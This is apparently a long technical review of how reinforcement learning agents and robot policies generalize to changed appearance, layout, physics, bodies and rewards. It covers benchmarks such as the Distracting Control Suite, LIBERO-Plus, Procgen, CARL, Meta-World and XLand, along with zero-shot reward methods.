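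These tables also have problems in how they classify methods. Prioritized Level Replay, which chooses the levels an agent should practice on, and Phasic Policy Gradient, which changes how the networks are trained, were both tested on Procgen. The first appears only under initial state and the second under both initial state and observation, although Procgen varies both regardless of the method being tested. Three methods appear in a separate column for all kinds of variation, including the standard regularization techniques that Cobbe and colleagues tested on a single game, CoinRun. The column probably means that a method could apply to any change, not that it has passed a test on each.

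With such coding, the difference between 33 and 27 methods means little. Kirk and colleagues write that researchers have studied visual changes more than the other kinds. Their tables clearly support the comparison with reward changes, but not the one with initial-state changes. Reward would still have the lowest count even if the coding had missed a dozen entries.

### Eleven protocols without an observation change

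In their study mapping, Wibowo and colleagues classified 11 published protocols by the components they change. Seven change the initial state, seven change the dynamics and one changes the reward, with some protocols counted under two components. None changes the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The absence of observation tests seems inconsistent with the 27 methods in the survey by Kirk and colleagues.

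Part of the explanation is the coding rule, which puts repainted scenes and moved targets under the initial state. Reclassifying the 11 protocols from their descriptions, using the convention of Kirk and colleagues, gives roughly these counts:

| Component | Wibowo and colleagues' coding | Kirk and colleagues' convention |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 7 | 5 |
| Dynamics | 7 | 7 |
| Observation | 0 | 2 |
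| Reward | 1 | At least 3 |
| Policy implementation | 0 | No such category |

The two observation tests come from Slaoui and colleagues (2020), who used new background colors in CartPole and a car-racing game, and Liu and colleagues (2024), who changed the lighting and textures in a shooting game, among other things. The extra reward tests come from studies with new target locations and new target speeds. The count is "at least" three because some other changes are ambiguous. For example, when Liu and colleagues switch the task from defending a line to defending a point, the goal arguably changes along with the map.

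Two out of 11 is still a smaller share than in the methods tables, where the rate of observation changes would give about four in 11 protocols. But a random draw at that rate would include two or fewer about one time in six, and this selection was not random. Wibowo and colleagues chose the studies to illustrate their taxonomy and say the selection is not a systematic review. They also note that the zeros don't imply a lack of such studies elsewhere, and they analyze camera changes and sensor noise from two other benchmarks in the same paper.

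Only six of the 11 selected protocols introduce the change purely between training and testing. Three introduce it while the agent continues to learn, and two do both. At least two of the six let the agent use experience from several test episodes, which Kirk and colleagues wouldn't count as zero-shot. The only protocol that Wibowo and colleagues code as changing the reward is one of the three with continued learning.

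So the coding rule accounts for the difference between zero and two observation tests. The choice of studies, and possibly chance, accounts for the rest. Applying Wibowo and colleagues' rule to the 55 environments would instead shrink the observation count. For example, environments that only change static backgrounds would count as initial-state changes, while those that move the camera would still count as observation changes. Kirk and colleagues' table doesn't separate these cases, so nobody could recode the environments from the table alone.

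### Benchmarks since the survey

More recent papers have filled some of the gaps in the table, but they use different categories, and none of the papers below repeats the count for the whole field.

The clearest change concerns reward. *Building2Building* (2026) is a benchmark for controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning, with 1,000 simulated buildings of each of six types. In one of its four settings, the building and the controls stay the same between training and testing, and only the reward function changes. Kirk and colleagues had found no environment that varied the reward alone. (The result is zero-shot only if the agent gets no further training under the new reward.)

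A second setting changes the building's dynamics but keeps the reward and available actions fixed. A third changes which devices the agent can control, which most taxonomies leave out. The fourth moves the agent to an environment with different observations and actions. *Building2Building* therefore allows comparisons between components within one domain, which was rarely practical with the environments in the survey. However, the domain is narrow, so results on heating systems may not apply to robots or games.

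Visual tests have also kept growing. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts earlier work into nearly the same four kinds of change as Kirk and colleagues. It lists Procgen and C-Procgen, a configurable version, under both layout and visual variation. It also describes a benchmark by Liu and colleagues (2025) for robot models that follow written instructions. That benchmark divides its tests into visual, semantic and execution changes. These categories don't match the four components neatly, so adding the benchmark to the old table would require classifying its tests one by one.

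Taxonomies can classify even the same older environment differently. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) groups environments by whether they vary the reward function, the transition function, the goal or task, or the states. It lists Atari's alternative game modes under transition functions, while Kirk and colleagues list them under dynamics, observation and initial state. It also separates new goals from new reward functions, which Kirk and colleagues combine. Comparing totals from the two lists therefore requires recoding each environment.

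The same paper makes a rare statement about how test values relate to training values. Its authors knew of no benchmark designed to withhold certain combinations of states from training and then test them, despite the large number of generalization benchmarks. Many environments in the survey would allow such tests, since they have several factors that a researcher can set.

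## Testing changed appearance, layout and dynamics

To judge how well agents cope with each kind of change, readers need test results, not just the number of benchmarks. They also need to know which cell each test belongs to and how the agents learned. Many of today's robot policies learned by imitation, copying the actions in recorded demonstrations, so their scores are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

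### Colors, backgrounds and cameras in simulated control

The standard tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a figure walk or catching a ball in a cup, always have the same camera, colors and plain background. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes all three and leaves the physics unchanged. It puts videos in the background, shifts the colors of objects and moves the camera, each on a severity scale from 0 to 1. At camera severity 0.2, for instance, the camera can differ from its usual position by up to 18 degrees in each of three angles and be 0.9 to 1.3 times its usual distance away.

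In one experiment, agents learned by reinforcement learning on the standard version and were then tested with one distraction at a time. They had seen only one value of each factor in training, so these tests belong in the observation-extrapolation cell. The best methods lost half their score at color severity 0.6 and at camera severity 0.2. Background changes hurt most, with the score halved by blending in less than 10% of an unfamiliar video.

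A graded scale like this shows roughly how large a change makes an agent fail. It doesn't show that agents handle color changes better than camera changes in general, because 0.2 on the color scale needn't be as large a change as 0.2 on the camera scale.

The suite's main benchmark is a different kind of test. It applies all three distractions together, in an "easy" and a "medium" setting, and the agents also train with them. Training and test values come from the same ranges, so the cell is observation with interpolation. A low score here mostly means that the agent failed to learn the task amid distractions. One standard algorithm, SAC with randomly cropped images, scored 836 without distractions, 182 in the easy setting and 113 in the medium one. Another, QT-Opt with the same cropping, began slightly lower at 820 but kept 317 and 165. (These figures are for distractions that stay fixed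 within an episode.)

Together, the distractions lowered the score more than expected from their separate effects. In the easy setting, QT-Opt kept 88% of its score with camera changes alone, 92% with color changes alone and 60% with new backgrounds alone. If these effects were independent, it would keep the product of the three shares, just under half, with all three combined, but it kept 39%. In the medium setting, where the distractions also moved during the episode, the same calculation gives 39%, but QT-Opt kept only 13%. Someone who tests one factor at a time may therefore overestimate how well an agent will do when several change at once.

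Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, built the DeepMind Control generalization benchmark on the same tasks, with a simpler protocol. The agent trains in one fixed environment and is then tested with either random colors or video backgrounds, so every test varies observations and requires extrapolation. Each change comes only in an "easy" and a "hard" version, so the benchmark doesn't measure performance at intermediate levels. The two video versions also differ in kind, since the easy one replaces only the sky and the hard one replaces the whole background.

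The paper's own method, SODA, trains the policy on ordinary images and trains the part of the network that processes images to represent an altered image in the same way as the original. The best version alters each image by blending it equally with a photograph of an unrelated scene. On the ball-catching task with easy video backgrounds, SODA scored 875, compared with 481 for the best of three earlier methods.

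It's debatable whether this is still extrapolation, because the blended photographs are part of training and frames from a video of a real place may resemble them. The results with random colors are better evidence, because those scenes look very little like the blended images. SODA scored 949 on them in the same task, and the best earlier method scored 563.

Hansen and Wang also trained an agent on random colors, in a task where a robot arm pushes a cube. This agent averaged 7.8 in tests with random colors, while SODA, which had never trained on them, averaged 18.0. The agent trained on random colors also scored lower in the original environment, with 9.3 against SODA's 21.3. Training on the test variation can make a task so hard to learn that the agent performs worse with or without that variation.

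According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later studies of the same benchmark mostly agreed that agents need strong alterations of this sort. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) used another visual variant of the control suite and likewise found data augmentation promising, while newer representation-learning methods fell short. This work is now mainly of historical interest because researchers have moved on to much larger robot policies.

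### Robot policies that take images and instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate," and outputs movements for a robot. It usually starts from a network pretrained on images and text. These models are often tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. By 2025, the best policies succeeded in over 97% of attempts.

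*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these policies while changing seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the policies. OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0</sub> were trained by imitation. RIPT-VLA started from OpenVLA-OFT and was trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the task.

| What changed | Component | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | π<sub>0</sub> |
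|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 97.1 | 97.5 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | Observation | 59.7 | 58.3 | 15.8 |
| Lighting | Observation | 85.8 | 87.9 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | Observation | 92.4 | 90.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | Observation | 76.7 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | Observation | 81.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Starting pose of the arm | Initial state | 37.2 | 36.7 | 6.6 |
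| Arrangement of objects | Initial state | 77.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 |

Reinforcement learning made almost no difference. RIPT-VLA's scores are within 3 points of OpenVLA-OFT's on every factor.

Most of these tests extrapolate beyond the LIBERO demonstrations. For example, the researchers moved the camera to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance. But OpenVLA-OFT is built on OpenVLA, which had already been trained on more than 970,000 recordings of various robots, and some of those may include similar views. It is therefore uncertain whether the tests also extrapolate beyond the policy's full training data.

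The camera test moves only the external camera, but OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. It scored 59.7% on this test, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. The test therefore partly measures whether the robot has another view to rely on.

The score for reworded instructions is also misleading, because the policies relied so little on instructions that rewording them could have little effect. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks hardly changed.

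The arrangement score combines two changes. Adding unrelated objects to the scene barely affected several of the policies, but success dropped sharply when the researchers moved the object the robot had to handle. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorized where objects were during training.

LIBERO-Plus sorts its 10,030 test tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference policies solved them, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. Success for these four policies therefore has to fall from one level to the next, whatever the researchers changed. The levels don't measure how severe a change is, so finding how far the camera can move before a policy fails requires the individual camera settings. The benchmark also omits tasks that all or most of the tested policies solved, so its scores don't estimate success under a randomly chosen change.

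Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes as well, with 2,000 trials for each pair. Let s<sub>00</sub> be OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with no change, s<sub>10</sub> and s<sub>01</sub> its rates with one change each, and s<sub>11</sub> its rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}}<\frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}}\times\frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

This is the same comparison Stone and colleagues made with their distractions. If one change leaves a policy with 80% of its usual success and the other leaves it with 60%, independent effects would leave it with 48% when both are applied. The measure was consistently negative, so pairs of changes reduced success more than independent effects would.

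#### The effect of more varied demonstrations

Training on more varied demonstrations can change which cell a test belongs in. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with changed cameras, lighting, textures, image noise, instructions and added objects. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training cameras were only 5 degrees away from the test cameras, so the 92.8% is closer to an interpolation result.

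The new demonstrations didn't vary the arm's starting pose, and the policy improved only from 21.7% to 30.3% on tests that did. It reached 79.5% overall, which a reader could mistake for broad robustness without checking which factors the training covered.

#### Results in late 2026

Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all of LIBERO-Plus for a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, 2.1 points above the strongest competitor. With a changed starting pose, the policy succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the best policy in the original benchmark. Its success rate was 91.2% with reworded instructions and 94.1% with new backgrounds. *ΔWAM* states that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

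These gains may depend on the underlying model as well as the method. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared its new method with a baseline on 1,506 of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one attempt at each. With both built on a model called Ovis-U1, the new method solved 71 camera tasks that the baseline failed and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With both built on another model, Wan, the figures were 31 and 28. The new method's main gain with Wan was on starting poses, the only factor it had not improved with Ovis-U1.

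Readers therefore have reason to be wary of claims that a method "improves camera robustness." They also need to know whether the compared policies had similar training data, because the test is easier for a policy trained with moved cameras.

### When reinforcement learning helps

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, found that reinforcement learning can improve robustness, although RIPT-VLA's results might suggest otherwise. Their comparison was also more direct. They trained one model, OpenVLA, in two ways to put an object on a plate. The imitation version copied 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes movements. More demonstrations brought no further improvement. The other version copied only 140 demonstrations and then learned by trial and error, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for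 placing it.

Training used 16 tables and 16 objects, with the object and plate at random places inside a rectangle. Most tests changed one factor and kept the rest as in training. The last two columns show how much of its training success each version kept:

| What changed | Imitation (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Kept, imitation | Kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1 | 93.8 | | |
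| New tables | 71.9 | 84.4 | 92% | 90% |
| Weak texture over the objects and arm | 71.9 | 83.3 | 92% | 89% |
| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 71% | 67% |
| New objects | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58% | 76% |
| Object and plate outside the rectangle | 56.8 | 80.7 | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 43% | 85% |

The first three changes are observation variation, and the two versions lost similar shares of their success under them. The last two are initial-state variation with extrapolation, and the version trained by reinforcement learning kept a far larger share of its success. New objects alter several components at once, since they look different, may be harder to grip and come with a new goal. Each change has at most two levels of severity, as with the texture, which makes up 30% or 50% of the image's intensity.

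In both versions, the arm always started from the same pose in training, so any other starting pose counts as extrapolation in the taxonomy. But a robot that learns by trial and error misses, drops things and has to recover, which takes its arm to many places that a planner's demonstrations never visit. Liu and colleagues plotted the movements and found that those from reinforcement learning covered a wider area and more hand angles. A new starting pose can therefore be outside the training contexts and still resemble situations the agent met partway through an episode.

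RIPT-VLA probably gained so little because its reinforcement learning had little left to learn from. It began from a policy that already succeeded in 97% of attempts, and it discarded every group of practice attempts that all succeeded or all failed. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' policy learned most of its behavior by trial and error, in scenes that varied more.

A more recent result fits this explanation. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a policy trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on LIBERO's own training scenes and instructions. Reinforcement learning changed the standard policy's scores by no more than 4 points on Swap and Task, the paper's two hardest kinds of test.

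Liu and colleagues studied only one simple simulated task, using demonstrations from a planner. Human demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections might narrow the difference.

### New levels in CoinRun and Procgen

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, and any collision with an obstacle kills it. The generator varies the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. Agents train on a fixed set of levels and then play new ones from the same generator. As in other seed-generated environments, the test levels vary layout and appearance together, and how they relate to the training levels is unknown.

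Cobbe and colleagues measured how the share of levels solved changes with the number of training levels. They compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one:

| Training levels | Small network, training (%) | Small network, test (%) | Deeper network, training (%) | Deeper network, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
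| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks memorize the levels and the deeper one has no advantage. With 4,000, the deeper network's train–test gap is under 2 points, while the small network's is almost 12. The number of training levels needed to generalize therefore depends on the agent as well as the game.

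The gap between scores on training levels and new levels also depends on the game. In a simple maze task, the deeper network (with added memory) still had a gap of nearly 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

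Cobbe and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce overfitting in agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Standard image classification techniques, such as covering random parts of the picture with colored rectangles, helped. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of them.

Procgen extends the approach to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In some games the gap was small even with small training sets, but only because the agents played badly on both training and test levels.

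In many of the games, training scores eventually rose as the training set grew. This is surprising, because in other kinds of machine learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set includes more easy levels, where agents can learn skills for the hard ones.

Agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, as in an ordinary video game, got through the first several levels of most games and seemed to be making progress. Their performance on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

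All these curves vary the size of the training set but not how different the test levels are, because every test level comes from the same generator. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) partly varies this difference by training on 500 CoinRun levels and testing on more difficult ones. Difficulty is an ordinal factor with three values, so this is extrapolation if the training levels were all easier. But a single step in difficulty changes the length, height and obstacles together, so we can't tell from the score which of these made the levels harder for the agent.

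Robot benchmarks now test layout more precisely than these games do. For instance, Liu and colleagues placed objects outside the rectangle used in training, so they knew exactly which positions were new.

### Agents trained from fixed data

In the experiments on CoinRun and Procgen, agents could play the training levels any number of times. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of others' actions and rewards and can't try actions itself. Offline learning matters where trial and error is dangerous or expensive, as in driving or medical treatment. Kirk and colleagues found few tests of how offline agents generalize and called for benchmarks.

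Mediratta, You and colleagues (2023) answered that call in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on recordings from a limited number of Procgen levels, and from a limited number of written requests in WebShop, a simulated shopping website, then tested them on new levels and requests. It is again unclear which cell the Procgen tests belong in, and a new shopping request is partly a new goal.

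Agents trained with the offline methods did worse on new levels than agents that had learned by playing. Plain imitation did better than the more elaborate offline methods, including those designed to use the recorded rewards. These methods try to identify which recorded actions were good and improve on them, which had made them attractive for learning within one environment, but the advantage didn't carry over to new levels.

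More varied recordings improved every method's performance on new levels, and variety mattered more than the amount of data. Similarly, in CoinRun, a hundred levels were too few however often the agent played them. The finding also agrees with LIBERO-Plus, where adding camera angles helped with camera changes but did little for changes in starting pose.

### Changed physics

None of the tests described so far changes only the physics. Fei and colleagues compared seven benchmarks for robot policies, and their table has columns for layout, background, lighting, camera, robot, language and image noise, but none for mass or friction. A policy could score 100% on LIBERO-Plus and still drop a bowl that is heavier than usual.

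The best-known tools for such tests use much simpler tasks. CARL, the collection of environments introduced in *Contextualize Me*, lets researchers set physical properties such as gravity or pole length in familiar control tasks. Researchers choose the range of each property, so CARL can test dynamics with any of the three relations.

The CARL experiments with pole lengths and update intervals suggest that telling an agent the physical values helps both inside and outside the training range. The evidence for values outside the range comes from one small task, CartPole.

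How the agent uses the values matters too. The simplest approach is to add them to its other inputs. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* instead used them to generate the weights of a small module within the policy network, so the agent could behave quite differently under different physics. This method generalized better than earlier approaches in several environments and was less affected by irrelevant context values.

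Outside a simulator, the true values of parameters such as friction may be unknown, and the agent has to infer them from what happens. This makes extrapolation harder, because the agent can fail either to estimate a value or to act well on a correct estimate. Suppose the warehouse robot trained on friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and now meets a floor with friction of 0.1. Its estimate may stop at 0.4, the lowest value it ever had to recognize. Or it may estimate 0.1 correctly and still not know how to drive on such a floor.

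A researcher can separate estimation errors from driving errors by testing the robot twice, once with its own estimate and once with the true value. If its success rate is 30% with the estimate and 70% with the true value, better estimation could raise the rate by up to 40 percentage points. If both rates are 30%, the failures come from how the robot drives.

Researchers should also report results from inside and outside the training range separately. Packer and colleagues found a large difference between the two on HalfCheetah, which an average would have hidden.

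### New robot bodies

Moving a policy to a different robot changes several components at once. Suppose a warehouse replaces a robot arm with one that has a longer forearm. The same command to a joint now moves the hand farther, which changes the dynamics. The new arm looks different in the camera image, which changes the observation. If it rests in a different position before each task, the initial state changes too. If it has an extra joint, the set of actions also changes, and the old policy has no output for that joint.

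The control software can keep the set of actions the same across different arms, as it did in the arm experiment that Wibowo and colleagues classify. For example, a policy may command the hand's position instead of the joint angles, and the software then computes the joint movements for each arm.

In a simulator, researchers can test the other changes separately. They can give the old arm the new one's appearance, which changes only the observation, or give the new arm the old one's appearance, which leaves only the mechanical differences. If success falls from 90% to 85% in the first test and to 50% in the second, the mechanical differences lower success much more than the change in appearance does. Swapping real arms shows only the combined effect.

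Whether a new body counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on which bodies the policy was trained on. If it was trained on only one arm, every other arm is extrapolation. If it was trained on forearms of 30 and 50 cm, a 40 cm forearm is interpolation, provided the rest of the arm is also within the training range. A seventh joint would still be new if every training arm had six, and the maze agents in *Breaking the Grid* mostly failed with extra actuators.

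The "robot" score in LIBERO-Plus comes from tests that change only the starting angles of the arm's joints. *ΔWAM* refers to its results as evidence about "changes in embodiment", but the arm has the same shape, weight and motors throughout. A score of 96.2% therefore doesn't show how the policy would control a different arm.

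## Testing new rewards and goals

An agent can often observe a change in physics or appearance. On a slippery floor, for example, the warehouse robot can detect that its wheels are spinning. But it may not be able to observe a new delivery goal, because the shelves and aisles stay the same. Someone has to tell the robot the new goal, or it has to find out by trying shelves.

This is a large part of why researchers rarely tested new rewards. Designers must specify the goal in a way that lets one policy succeed in every context, so the test result also depends on how they specify it. For example, a robot may go to the wrong shelf because it misinterpreted its instructions or because it navigated badly.

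A researcher can separate these two failures by specifying the same goals in two ways. Suppose the robot reaches the right shelf 45% of the time with written instructions and 85% of the time with exact coordinates. Both tests use the same trips, so the 40-point difference comes from how the robot handles the instructions.

### Five ways to specify a goal

Whether a new goal is interpolation or extrapolation depends on what the specification covered in training. The table gives a warehouse example for each way of specifying a goal:

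| How the robot learns the goal | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | Shelves 5 to 50 m from the start | A shelf 30 m away | A shelf 80 m away |
| Written instruction | "Bring two boxes," "Bring four boxes" | "Bring three boxes" | "Stack the boxes" |
| Samples of the new reward | Energy penalties of 0.1 to 0.5 | A penalty of 0.3 | A penalty of 0.9, or a new penalty for noise |
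| Demonstration | Deliveries in aisles 1 to 10 | A delivery to a new shelf in aisle 6 | A delivery in aisle 15, or a demonstration of sorting |
| Interaction only | A hidden target in aisles 1 to 10 | A new hidden target in aisle 6 | A hidden target in aisle 15, or a hidden rule for sorting |

A new target position within the trained area is a mild change, because the robot still drives to a shelf and puts down a parcel. Stacking or sorting is a new type of task, which counts as extrapolation along a cardinal factor. A paper that reports success on "new goals" should state which kind it tested.

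A target state can be given as coordinates or as a picture. If the picture shows the target in unfamiliar lighting, the robot could fail to reach a shelf it has visited many times.

Instructions rarely allow ordinary interpolation, because most words other than numbers have no order. A new instruction usually combines familiar words in a new way or contains an unfamiliar one. Rewording an old instruction, as LIBERO-Plus does, doesn't change the goal. Seven of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues give the agent instructions in language, and all seven vary the reward.

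Reward samples are situations paired with their rewards. The agent has to work out the rule behind them, so the samples must include the situations that matter. If no sample includes a blocked fire exit, the robot can't learn from them that blocking one now carries a 10-point penalty.

A demonstration has a similar weakness, because several goals can explain the same behavior. If a worker carries a parcel to a red shelf at the back of a building, the goal could be the red shelf or the back of the building. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a robot that learned to fetch apples when told to "get the fruit." One user may want any fruit, so the robot should treat an orange like an apple, while another may want only apples. The kitchen and the instruction are the same for both users, so the robot can't tell them apart.

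Peng and colleagues resolve this by asking the user. When the robot fails, the user demonstrates the task once. Software looks for the smallest change to the scene, such as a different color of fruit, that would have made the robot act as the user did. The user then says whether the changed property matters. If it doesn't, the software makes copies of the demonstration with other values of the property and trains the policy on them. The method reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but it isn't zero-shot because it includes further training. The original policies also learned by imitation.

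If the agent can learn about the new reward or goal only through interaction, it has to explore. Its score depends on how well it searches and remembers as well as how well it performs the task. The agent may receive a reward along the way that helps it search, or it may learn only at the end that it has succeeded.

### Held-out tasks in Meta-World

Meta-World, which Yu and colleagues released in 2019, contains 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Its original protocols include tests of both new positions and new types of task:

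| Protocol | Training | Test | Adaptation before the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One task in many positions | Same task, new positions | Yes |
| ML10 | 10 tasks | 5 other tasks | Yes |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | 5 other tasks | Yes |
| MT10 | 10 tasks | Same 10 tasks | No |
| MT50 | 50 tasks | Same 50 tasks | No |

ML stands for meta-learning, in which an agent practices learning new tasks quickly. In the ML protocols, the agent isn't given the goal. It uses rewards from a few trial episodes in the test task to adjust before researchers measure its success. ML1 is mostly interpolation, because the new positions come from the same region as the old ones. ML10 and ML45 require extrapolation to new types of task. None of the three is zero-shot, but Kirk and colleagues say researchers could adapt Meta-World for zero-shot tests.

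The MT (multi-task) protocols need no adaptation, but they have no held-out types of task. The agent receives a label for each task, such as "task 7." Labels work for familiar tasks, but "task 51" would be meaningless to an agent trained on the first 50. To turn ML45 into a zero-shot test, researchers would have to replace the labels with something an agent could interpret for a new task, such as an instruction or a picture of the result.

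Even after adaptation, the best methods in the original experiments succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts at the held-out tasks, though those methods are now old. Failures are also hard to interpret because a new task usually involves a new object. An agent that has opened drawers and now has to turn a dial faces a new goal, a new layout and a mechanism that moves differently.

### Held-out games in XLand

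XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, tests agents on new goals without adaptation. The agents play in simulated 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players. Each goal is a logical combination of simple relations, such as "be near the purple sphere" or "see the opponent," and the agent receives the goal as an input. A generator can combine the relations into an enormous number of games.

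The final agents had trained on about 3.4 million tasks, drawn from roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind tested them on held-out generated games and on games that its researchers wrote by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward in every test level that a human could solve.

Earning some reward is a low standard, since an agent could do so in a game it mostly loses. The held-out games also contain little that is entirely new. "Hide from the opponent" may be a new goal for the agent, but it uses the familiar relation "see," negated. Most of these tests are therefore closer to combinatorial interpolation than to extrapolation. If a goal used an unfamiliar relation, such as "balance the sphere on the cube," the agent would have no trained input for that relation.

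XLand's main results don't isolate the effect of changing the goal, because worlds, goals and other players can all change together. The generator could hold the world and the players fixed while changing only the goal, but independent researchers can't run this test because DeepMind hasn't released the environment.

### Training before the reward is known

Other research keeps the environment the same and changes only the reward. The agent first explores, or learns from recorded exploration, without a task. It receives a reward function only at test time and must act on it immediately.

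Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compare several ways of doing this. Most of them describe each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called features. During training, the software draws random lists of weights z, treats the weighted sum of the features as a reward, and learns a policy for each such reward. One network represents all of these policies and takes z as an input. When the real reward r arrives, the software finds the weights that reproduce it best:

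$$z_r=\arg\min_z\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(r(s)-\varphi(s)^{\top}z\right)^2\right]$$

This is ordinary linear regression. The agent then follows the policy for z<sub>r</sub>, with no further training.

If some weighting of the features reproduces the reward exactly, and training has gone perfectly, the resulting policy is optimal. Training covers the family of such rewards in advance, so testing on a new member usually tests interpolation. A reward that no weighting can reproduce lies outside the family.

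Suppose the robot has only two features, one marking the left half of the warehouse and one marking the right half. It can represent a reward for staying in the left half. But suppose the real reward is 1 at a single shelf in the left half and 0 everywhere else. If 5% of the recorded positions in the left half are at that shelf, the best fit gives every position in the left half a reward of 0.05. The robot then has no reason to prefer that shelf to any other position in the left half.

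Better features can avoid this problem without reproducing the reward. Touati and colleagues give the example of a loop of n positions, where the agent can move left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, are enough for an optimal policy for reaching any position. The reconstructed reward is a smooth curve instead of a single spike, but it peaks at the goal, so an agent that follows it gets there despite the poor fit.

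#### What the 2022 tests found

Touati and colleagues tested 11 methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. One task was to reach 20 different goals in a maze. The other 12 were movements such as standing, walking, running and jumping, with four each for a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The agents learned from three sets of recordings, each made by a different exploration method, and the researchers repeated every combination ten times.

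In the maze, the agent received the target position, and for the other tasks it received 10,000 reward samples. Touati and colleagues call the first case truly zero-shot and the second "few-shot, zero-planning." Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot excludes data from the test contexts but permits a description of them, so whether the second case qualifies is debatable. Even if the 10,000 samples count as a description, they are much more detailed than a sentence.

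Scores are percentages of the score achieved by TD3, a standard algorithm trained on the same recordings with the real reward. The best method, forward-backward representations, learns its features together with a prediction of which states the agent will visit later. Its agent never received the real reward in training, but it averaged 81% overall and 85% on the most favorable recordings. The second-best method averaged 74%.

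These tests vary the reward while keeping the body and its physics the same, which most environments in the survey don't allow. But they don't classify the test rewards by their relation to training. For example, running is an ordinal extrapolation if the recordings contain only slow movement, but interpolation if they contain faster movement too. Touati and colleagues warn that the methods won't cover tasks too different from the recorded actions. All of their environments were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result.

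Authors could make such results easier to classify by reporting, for each task, how much error remains when the features are used to reproduce the reward and how far the required behavior is from anything in the recordings.

#### Behavioral foundation models

Researchers now call large versions of these agents behavioral foundation models. The weights z act as a prompt, and a user can derive them from a reward, a target pose or a movement to copy. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) applied such a model to a simulated humanoid. The model tracked motions, reached poses and optimized new rewards without further training. It was competitive with methods built for specific tasks and did better than earlier reward-free methods.

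Because one model accepts several kinds of prompt, researchers can compare its performance across them. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes another humanoid model and tests it with poses and motions from two motion-capture collections, LAFAN1 and AMASS. In the same simulator, the average error in reaching poses was 1.10 with LAFAN1 and a third higher, 1.47, with AMASS. The error in tracking motions was slightly lower with AMASS, at 1.03 compared with 1.08. Testing only motion tracking would have missed the difference in pose error. However, the AMASS poses may be harder to reach, and researchers would need a reference agent to rule that out.

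The same tests include a change of simulator, which is closer to a change in dynamics. Switching simulators lowered the model's average return on reward tasks by about 7%, from 221.9 to 207.3.

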